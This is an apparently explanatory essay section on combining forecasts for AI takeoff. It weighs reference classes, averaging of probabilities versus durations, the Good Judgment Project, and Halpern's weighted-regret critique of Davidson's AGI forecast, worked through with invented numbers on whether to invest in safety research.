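Choosing a reference class carefully can also improve forecasts. In *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables*, Theising (2024) used data on 21,808 US firms between 1950 and 2019 to test ways of choosing a class that is neither too broad nor too small. Theising ranked past firms by how closely they matched the firm being forecast on several measures, then used the closest matches, at least 20 of them, as the reference class. The distribution of their later sales growth was the forecast.

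He then checked where each firm's actual growth fell in its forecast distribution. If the forecasts are well calibrated, about a tenth of firms should fall in each tenth of the distribution. Past profit margins and past sales growth were good measures for choosing the class. When he began by compressing many overlapping measures into a few combined ones, results improved by 38% to 71%, depending on how far ahead the forecast was.

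Compression like this would also help with overlapping features in feature-by-feature matching, but discovering which measures overlap takes a large data set. Theising also has to assume that the relationship between a firm's past and its future growth stays much the same. Yudkowsky's main objection in the case of takeoff is that the relationship will change once AI does the research. Good calibration across thousands of firms also doesn't guarantee a useful forecast for each one, since forecasts based on a single class containing every firm can be well calibrated too.

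### The Good Judgment Project

The best-known evidence for using comparison classes comes from forecasting tournaments. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reviews this evidence, and was written two years before Kokotajlo proposed dropping the phrase "outside view". From 2011 to 2015, the US intelligence research agency IARPA ran a tournament in which five teams and a control group answered hundreds of questions, mostly about geopolitics in the coming year. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won using forecasts from thousands of volunteers.

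The project gave about an hour of training to some randomly chosen volunteers. In the first year, the training could cover comparison classes and base rates, averaging, statistical models and common biases. Trained volunteers were more accurate than untrained ones in all four years. They also made more predictions per question, which explains part of the improvement, but the training seems to have helped directly too.

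Random assignment makes this good evidence for the training as a whole, but the evidence for comparison classes in particular is weaker. Trained volunteers labelled their explanations with the principles they had used, and comparison classes were the only principle with a significant positive correlation with accuracy. However, the volunteers chose when to use them. They may have done so mainly on questions with an obvious class, and those questions may have been easier, as in the invented example about conflicts.

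The tournament also provides some evidence on combining. The project's official forecasts, which pooled the volunteers' answers, beat the control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, and did at least as well as the best individual forecasters. Kokotajlo reasons that some volunteers must have relied heavily on the outside view, so using it as often as possible would not have beaten the pooled forecast. This is plausible, but nobody tested it directly.

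The project's winning method pooled the answers and then pushed the result closer to 0% or 100%. Like multiplying odds, this makes sense if people have different pieces of evidence. One way to do it is to raise the odds to a power. Squaring them, for example, would turn the invented 32.5% chance of a jump into about 19%. A tournament has hundreds of resolved questions for estimating the right power, but a takeoff forecaster would have to guess it.

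Tetlock's earlier tournament, from 1987 to 2003, compared "hedgehogs", experts who explain most things with one big idea, with "foxes", who draw on many. The foxes did better, which favours combining comparisons. But simple statistical rules, some of which just extended the trend in the case at hand, beat both groups. A supporter of the technology class could reasonably cite that result against adding a theory about apes.

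### Why averages do well

Statisticians have tested averaging far more thoroughly than analogies. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, reviewed more than 200 publications and called the finding that combining improves accuracy "virtually unanimous". The organisers of a competition using 1,001 economic time series tried two ways of combining forecasts. Both did well against the individual methods, and the simple average did better than the other combination.

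Averaging works because errors partly cancel. Suppose two removal firms estimate how many hours a house move will take. Neither tends to guess too high or too low, their errors have the same variance *σ*² (average squared size), and the correlation between the errors is *r*. The error of the averaged estimate is half the sum of the two errors, so its variance is (*σ*² + *σ*² + 2*rσ*²) / 4, or *σ*²(1 + *r*) / 2. If the errors are uncorrelated, averaging halves the variance. If *r* is 0.8, averaging cuts the variance by only 10%, and if *r* is 1, it doesn't reduce the variance at all.

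With *N* equally good forecasts, the variance becomes *σ*²(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*) / *N*. The table shows this as a share of a single forecast's variance.

| Correlation between errors | 2 forecasts | 5 forecasts | 20 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 60% | 52.5% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 92% | 90.5% |

When errors are correlated, extra forecasts soon add little. One study in Clemen's review found that most of the improvement came from the first two or three forecasts. The formula gives a similar result at a correlation of 0.5, where three forecasts achieve two-thirds of the possible reduction.

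Averaging forecasts doesn't remove a bias they all share. If two removal firms estimate a job without looking in the loft, both estimates will be too low, and so will the average. Davidson's low forecast for AGI had this problem because every rule he combined ignored what AI systems could already do.

Equal weights do well, even though one forecast is usually better than another, because the gain from using the right weights is often small and finding them takes data. Suppose two firms' forecasts have error variances of 1 and 1.5, and the correlation between their errors is 0.5. The best weights are about 0.70 on the first and 0.30 on the second, which give the combined forecast an error variance of 0.88. Equal weights give 0.93, which is less than 6% higher.

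A customer who doesn't know the best weights has to estimate them from past moves, and will get them somewhat wrong. If the errors follow a bell curve, the customer needs about 20 past moves before the estimated weights do as well as equal weights on average, and would need many more if the firms were closer in quality. This helps explain why weights based on estimated correlations performed poorly in the studies Clemen describes.

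Green and Armstrong (2015) make a broader case for simplicity. They found 97 comparisons of simple and complex forecasting methods in 32 papers, none of which favoured complexity on balance. In the 25 papers with numerical comparisons, complexity increased error by 27% on average. However, they define simplicity very broadly, to include any method that decision makers can easily understand. Theising's results for firms show that extra complexity can be worthwhile when there are enough data to support it.

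An equally weighted average can also be less accurate than the better estimate alone. If the two firms' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging their removal estimates beats using the better firm's estimate only when the other firm's error variance is less than about 1.7 times as large. A customer who has good reason to think one firm's estimates are very inaccurate should ignore them.

When Paul Newbold and Clive Granger published an early comparison of forecasting methods in 1974, several statisticians who discussed it objected to combining forecasts. They argued that if adding a second forecast improves the first, the first model must have been wrong. Roodman's objection to averaging Cotra's anchors is similar. A forecaster who can find and fix the fault in a model should do so, but the case for combining is that people often can't, and that two faulty models may each contain information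 the other lacks.

### What carries over to takeoff

The tests of averaging involved many cases, known outcomes and feedback on errors. None of these are available for AI takeoff, and the evolution class has only one main member. Nobody knows the error variance of either comparison or the correlation between their errors, so we can't use the formulas above to calculate how much averaging the two comparisons would help.

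One result carries over because it follows from arithmetic. A common way to score a probability is to square the gap between it and the outcome, counting a jump as 1 and no jump as 0. Lower scores are better. The table shows these scores for the invented chances of a jump.

| Forecast | Score if there is a jump | Score if there is no jump |
|---|---|---|
| Technology class, 5% | 0.903 | 0.003 |
| Evolution class, 60% | 0.160 | 0.360 |
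| Picking one of these by coin toss, on average | 0.531 | 0.181 |
| Equal average, 32.5% | 0.456 | 0.106 |

Averaging the two forecasts gives a lower squared error, on average, than choosing between them by coin toss. The difference is the square of half the distance between the forecasts, 0.275², or about 0.076, whichever outcome occurs. Showing this requires no data from past takeoffs, and it holds even if both forecasts are poor.

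But hardly anyone in this dispute proposes choosing a class by coin toss. The average never beats the better of the two forecasts here, so whether choosing beats averaging depends on how reliably someone can identify the better one. If there will be a jump, a person who chooses a class does better on average than the averaged forecast of 32.5% only if they have more than a 60% chance of choosing evolution. If there won't be a jump, they need more than a 71% chance of choosing technology. Hanson and Yudkowsky may each believe their method is that reliable, but neither has a record on similar questions that would show it.

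Someone who favours averaging can reply that the lack of data strengthens the case for equal weights. If estimated weights can need 20 outcomes to catch up with equal ones, zero takeoffs are too few to estimate them from. This is a good argument against giving the evolution class a weight of exactly 0.27, and a good reason to distrust small adjustments that move the forecast in the direction its author prefers.

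The evidence for equal weights is weaker against someone who would leave a comparison out altogether. Equal weights do well when the forecasts are of roughly similar quality, and one case of evolution can't show whether that is true here. A critic who thinks the comparison with apes is a loose analogy, or that technology's record will stop applying once AI does the research, is claiming that one forecast is much worse than the other. The studies in Clemen's review can't refute that claim, because they involved forecasts of quantities for which people could check past performance.

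Equal weights also depend on what counts as one comparison. Forecasters can't use the evidence that simple averages perform well to decide whether to split technology into two classes. Economic forecasters face the same ambiguity when they decide whether to count two similar models as one, but it matters less because they can check the resulting averages against thousands of outcomes.

A test more relevant to AI takeoff would use questions on which the two kinds of comparison disagree. Researchers could disguise past cases, as Litsiou and colleagues did with the space mission, and ask forecasters whether a jump followed. One group would see only evidence from earlier technologies and another only evidence from biological evolution. The researchers would then compare the accuracy of each group's forecasts with that of the two groups' average. AI Impacts' 38 trends could supply technological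 cases, but the researchers would also need biological ones, because a test using only technologies would favour the technology class.

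## What a single averaged forecast leaves out when decisions are made

Averaging the technology and evolution comparisons may hide information people need before acting on a forecast, even if it makes the forecast more accurate. How much it hides depends partly on whether the forecaster averages probabilities or speeds.

### Averaging probabilities and averaging speeds

Suppose one forecast is that takeoff will last about 20 years and another is that it will last about 2 years (both figures are invented). Their equally weighted average is 11 years, which is unlikely under either forecast. A government that planned for 11 years would act far too slowly if the 2-year forecast was right.

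The average also depends on whether we average durations or speeds. Forecasts of a 2-year takeoff and a 20-year takeoff have an average duration of 11 years. Their speeds are 50% and 5% of the takeoff per year, which average to 27.5% and imply a takeoff of about 3.6 years.

Averaging probabilities avoids both problems. The forecaster gives a 50% chance of a takeoff lasting around 2 years and a 50% chance of one lasting around 20.

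*Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) compares these two kinds of averaging for epidemic models. In its example, one model predicts about 100 cases with a standard deviation of 10, and another predicts about 120 with a standard deviation of 5. Averaging the probabilities gives a forecast with a peak near each model's prediction, while averaging the case numbers gives a single peak at 110. Both forecasts have a mean of 110, but if a hospital could handle at most 125 cases, the chance of exceeding that limit would be about 8% with averaged probabilities and 2% with averaged case numbers.

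The two ways of averaging can differ much more for takeoff. If the forecasts are bell curves centered on 2 and 20 years, with standard deviations of half a year and 4 years, averaging their probabilities gives about a 1% chance that takeoff lasts between 6 and 12 years, while averaging their durations at each percentile gives 66%.

Howerton and colleagues wanted a way to choose how to combine forecasts that can't be checked against outcomes, as with takeoff. They recommend averaging probabilities if each model describes a different possible future, and averaging values if the models are noisy attempts to describe the same one. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, averaging values has worked better when the individual forecasts have large biases. But takeoff forecasts of 2 and 20 years, like Cotra's anchors, come from rival accounts of AI, so averaging probabilities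 seems right here.

The invented 32.5% chance of a jump is the average of 5% from one comparison and 60% from the other, and a reader who sees only the average can't tell that the two were so far apart. Because it averages probabilities, it doesn't predict a takeoff halfway between smooth and abrupt.

### Halpern's review of Davidson's report

Joseph Halpern, a Cornell computer scientist who reviewed Davidson's full report, made a similar complaint about its forecast of when AGI will arrive. He called the report the most serious attempt at such an estimate he had seen, but he wouldn't have bet money on its conclusions. The draft he read put the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 7%. He thought this was probably as reasonable as any other single number, but doubted that a single number was the right goal.

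Davidson weighted several models and averaged their forecasts. Halpern objected that the average no longer showed how little confidence anyone should have in it, and compared a coin known to be fair with one whose bias is completely unknown. Someone who has to give a single probability of heads would say one half for both coins, despite knowing much more about the fair one.

He also thought the probability of AGI by 2036 mattered mainly for guiding decisions, which the report barely discussed. He would have kept the models separate, given each a weight, and chosen the action that minimises weighted regret. He suspected that ten smart people would think of many factors that Davidson had missed and that none of the weighted models would cover, such as a government hostile to AI research.

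Supporters of single probabilities can reasonably reply that although the chance of heads on one toss is the same for both coins, a full set of beliefs about each coin distinguishes them. If every possible bias is equally likely, the chance of two heads in a row is one third for the unknown coin, compared with one quarter for the fair coin. After one head, the chance of another rises to two thirds for the unknown coin and stays at one half for the fair one. Davidson also had such beliefs, and published the models and weights behind his average. So part of Halpern's objection is about what to report, but publishing more numbers doesn't answer the rest, which is about how to decide.

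Davidson granted that combining the models suits people who maximise expected utility, meaning the probability-weighted average payoff, but may not suit people who use another decision rule. He wanted to start with the simplest analysis. Comparing decision rules would have meant listing possible actions and estimating how good each would be if AGI arrived at various times, which would have made the project much more ambitious. He also accepted that his results were only one perspective.

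### How weighted regret works

Regret is the difference between the payoff someone gets and the best payoff they could have had. Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, turn this into a rule:

1. For each possible outcome, subtract an option's payoff from the best payoff available.
2. For each model, average these regrets using that model's probabilities.
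3. Multiply the result by the model's weight, after scaling the weights so that the largest is 1.
4. Score each option by its highest weighted regret under any model, and choose the option with the lowest score.

In the main example, a baker's robot falls down some stairs while carrying 1,000 cupcakes. If the stairs are ten feet high, one cupcake broke, which the client will accept, but if they are fifteen feet high, ten broke, which the client won't. Delivering the cupcakes gains the robot 10,000 if they are acceptable and loses it 10,000 if they aren't. The robot can also go back for new cupcakes and get nothing, or spend 4,999 to open the box and check before deciding.

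If the two heights are equally likely, checking has an expected payoff of 1, while carrying on and going back each have an expected payoff of 0. Going back becomes the best choice if the chance of the higher stairs is 51%, and carrying on does if the chance of the lower stairs is 51%. The robot has no grounds for distinguishing between probabilities this close. With equal weights, checking is the best choice under the regret rule by a wide margin, because its highest regret is 4,999, compared with 10,000 for each of the other options.

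Evidence also changes the weights. Suppose a passer-by says that the first 100 cupcakes are intact. The chance of this is 90% if one cupcake broke and about 35% if ten did, so the scaled weight on ten broken cupcakes falls from 1 to about 0.39. The regret rule and expected utility then both favour carrying on. If evidence keeps favouring one model, the two rules eventually agree. But Halpern and Leung warn that updating the weights this way is appropriate only if the process producing the evidence stays the same. Takeoff may break that condition, since AI systems could take over research from people.

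### Davidson's example of investing in AI safety

In his reply, Davidson worked out how the two rules could disagree about whether to invest in AI safety research. He assumed these payoffs:

| | AGI is near | AGI is far |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 3 | 0 |
| Don't invest | 1 | 1 |

He then supposed we have five equally weighted models, four of which predict that AGI is far and one that it is near. The expected payoff from investing is 3 × 1/5, or 0.6. Not investing has a payoff of 1 in either case, so it maximises expected utility.

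If AGI is far, investing has a regret of 1, because it yields nothing and not investing would have yielded 1. If AGI is near, not investing has a regret of 2. The models have equal weights, so each has a scaled weight of 1, and the highest regret is 1 for investing and 2 for not investing. The regret rule therefore favours investing. Davidson concluded that minimising regret may favour preparing for AGI when preparation is very important under one reasonable model and less is at stake under the others.

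The regret rule and expected utility disagree in Davidson's example only because the four models that agree are counted separately, a weakness Davidson doesn't mention. If we merge those four into one model with 80% of the weight, the scaled weight on the other model is 0.25. The weighted regret of not investing then falls from 2 to 0.5, while that of investing stays at 1, so the regret rule now favours not investing. Expected utility gives the same answer however we group the models. With these payoffs and two models, one certain that AGI is near and one certain that it is far, the two rules agree at every weight.

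Counting them separately also means that the regret rule would favour investing even if 99 of 100 equally weighted models predicted that AGI was far off. This caution might appeal to someone who thinks the 99 models share a mistake, but it seems excessive if they rest on independent evidence.

### The same payoffs applied to a jump

Now suppose that investing in safety has a payoff of 3 if there is a jump and 0 if there isn't, while not investing again has a payoff of 1. If *p* is the chance of a jump, investing has an expected payoff of 3*p*, so it is the better choice when *p* is above one third. With the usual invented figures of 5% from technology and 60% from evolution, the pooled chance is above one third when evolution's weight is more than about 0.515.

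At equal weights, investing has an expected payoff of 0.975, just below the payoff of 1 from not investing. Raising the weight on the evolution reference class from 0.50 to 0.52 would reverse the decision, and nobody can justify a weight to that precision.

The regret rule favours investing at equal weights:

| Option | Expected regret if technology is right | Expected regret if evolution is right | Higher of the two |
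|---|---|---|---|
| Invest | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Don't invest | 0.10 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

But this rule also has a threshold, favouring investment once evolution's weight passes about 0.44, so the two rules disagree only between 0.44 and 0.515. A forecaster who can't defend a choice between 0.50 and 0.52 probably can't defend one between 0.43 and 0.45 either. Observing smooth progress could also change the answer. If smooth progress has a probability of 0.9 under technology and 0.5 under evolution, as in the earlier example of updating, evolution's scaled weight falls from 1 to 0.56, and both rules favour not investing.

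The payoffs can matter more than the weights. If investing paid 25 after a jump, it would be worthwhile whenever the chance of a jump was above 4%, so even someone who relied entirely on the technology comparison would invest. If it paid only 1.5, the chance would have to be above 67%, and even someone who relied entirely on the evolution comparison wouldn't invest. In either case, the decision doesn't require combining the comparisons, so it makes sense to check the payoffs before arguing about weights.

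The gap between 5% and 60% matters even to someone who maximises expected utility, because it affects how much further research is worth. Suppose, with the original payoffs and equal weights, that a study could show which comparison was right before anyone had to decide. If the evolution comparison was right, investing would have an expected payoff of 1.8. If the technology comparison was right, not investing would have a payoff of 1. The average is 1.4, compared with 1 without the study, so the study would be worth up to 0.4. If both comparisons had given 32.5%, learning which one was right would be worth nothing.

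Halpern and Leung acknowledge another drawback of using regret. Adding an option can change how the existing ones rank, even if nobody would choose the new option. In the takeoff example, suppose evolution's weight is 0.4, so that both rules favour not investing. Then someone proposes a crash programme that yields 5 after a jump but loses 3 without one. The weighted regrets become 1.07 for investing, 1.60 for not investing and 3.80 for the crash programme. The regret rule now favours ordinary investment, although the crash programme is the worst choice under both rules. An advocate could exploit this by proposing extravagant plans.

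### Reporting a range or planning for both outcomes

A forecaster could also report that the chance of a jump is between 5% and 60%. In their review of Davidson's draft, Hájek and Strasser thought his 7.3% was too precise for such a vague question, and suggested either a wider range or an "imprecise probability". If the probability is imprecise, the evidence doesn't justify any exact number, so we can't simply pick one from the range.

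A range shows the disagreement more clearly, but it doesn't settle whether to invest. With the original payoffs, investing is worthwhile at 60% and not at 5%. Someone who wants to guard against a low payoff could choose the option whose lowest expected payoff is highest. Investing has an expected payoff of 0.15 at the bottom of the range, so this rule favours not investing. Minimising the largest unweighted regret is also cautious, but it guards against a missed opportunity and favours investing.

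*Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* argues that people sometimes can't assign probabilities at all, that this may be true of some problems raised by AI, and that the resulting issues for decision theory are unresolved. As a small example, two cautious decision rules can lead to opposite recommendations.

Planners can instead look for actions that work reasonably well whether or not a jump occurs. Climate researchers do something similar with standard scenarios for how societies might develop. Someone in the discussion of *Model Based Policy Analysis under Deep Uncertainty* suggested looking for policies that perform well enough in several scenarios and letting the people affected help choose among them.

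LawAI's *Radical Optionality* (2026) takes this approach to AI regulation. Governments may stifle innovation or lock in bad rules if they act too early, but they may lose the chance to act if they wait. The essay recommends building the capacity to govern AI now, because it takes a long time to build and would be useful to both optimists and pessimists.

People with very different forecasts can support the same policies. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, written jointly by people behind both works and published in Asterisk in November 2025, supports transparency from developers, independent audits and better government capacity to track AI. It also opposes letting AI control critical systems on its own or improve itself without monitoring. Neither side expects a discontinuity, so their agreement doesn't show that people who disagree about jumps would also agree on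 policy. But the two sides expect very different speeds of progress, and they didn't need to average their forecasts to find these policies.

A modest precaution can make the exact weight much less important. Suppose a third option, limited preparation, has a payoff of 2 after a jump and 0.9 without one. At equal weights, its expected payoff is about 1.26, higher than that of either investing fully or doing nothing. It has the highest expected payoff at any weight on evolution between about 0.07 and 0.77, and it is also the best option under the regret rule at equal weights. People who disagree strongly about how much weight evolution should get could therefore all support it.

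Preparation has this advantage only because it loses little if no jump occurs. If it were worth only 0.5 without a jump, it would be no better than tossing a coin between full investment and none, and it would never beat both. Some precautions could also do harm. A strict rule that prevents a disaster after a jump could block useful technology if no jump occurs, and the regret rule might then favour doing less.

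### Why a choice still involves weights

Someone who refuses to average still has to decide whether to invest, and doing nothing amounts to deciding not to. With the original payoffs, a person who doesn't invest acts like an expected-utility maximiser whose weight on evolution is below 0.515, while investing implies a higher weight. Planning for both outcomes doesn't avoid this implicit weighting, because a government with a limited budget must decide how much to spend on each.

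This reply shows that Halpern's method can't avoid the dispute over evolution's weight. The method keeps the 5% and 60% separate, but whoever uses it must still decide how much weight to give each one. The reply doesn't prove that everyone should use one averaged probability. A person who minimises regret may change their mind when someone adds the crash programme as an option, and no fixed probability would explain that change.

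A forecaster can report both original figures and their weights alongside the 32.5%. Someone who trusts the evolution reference class less, or would rather minimise regret, can then redo the calculation.
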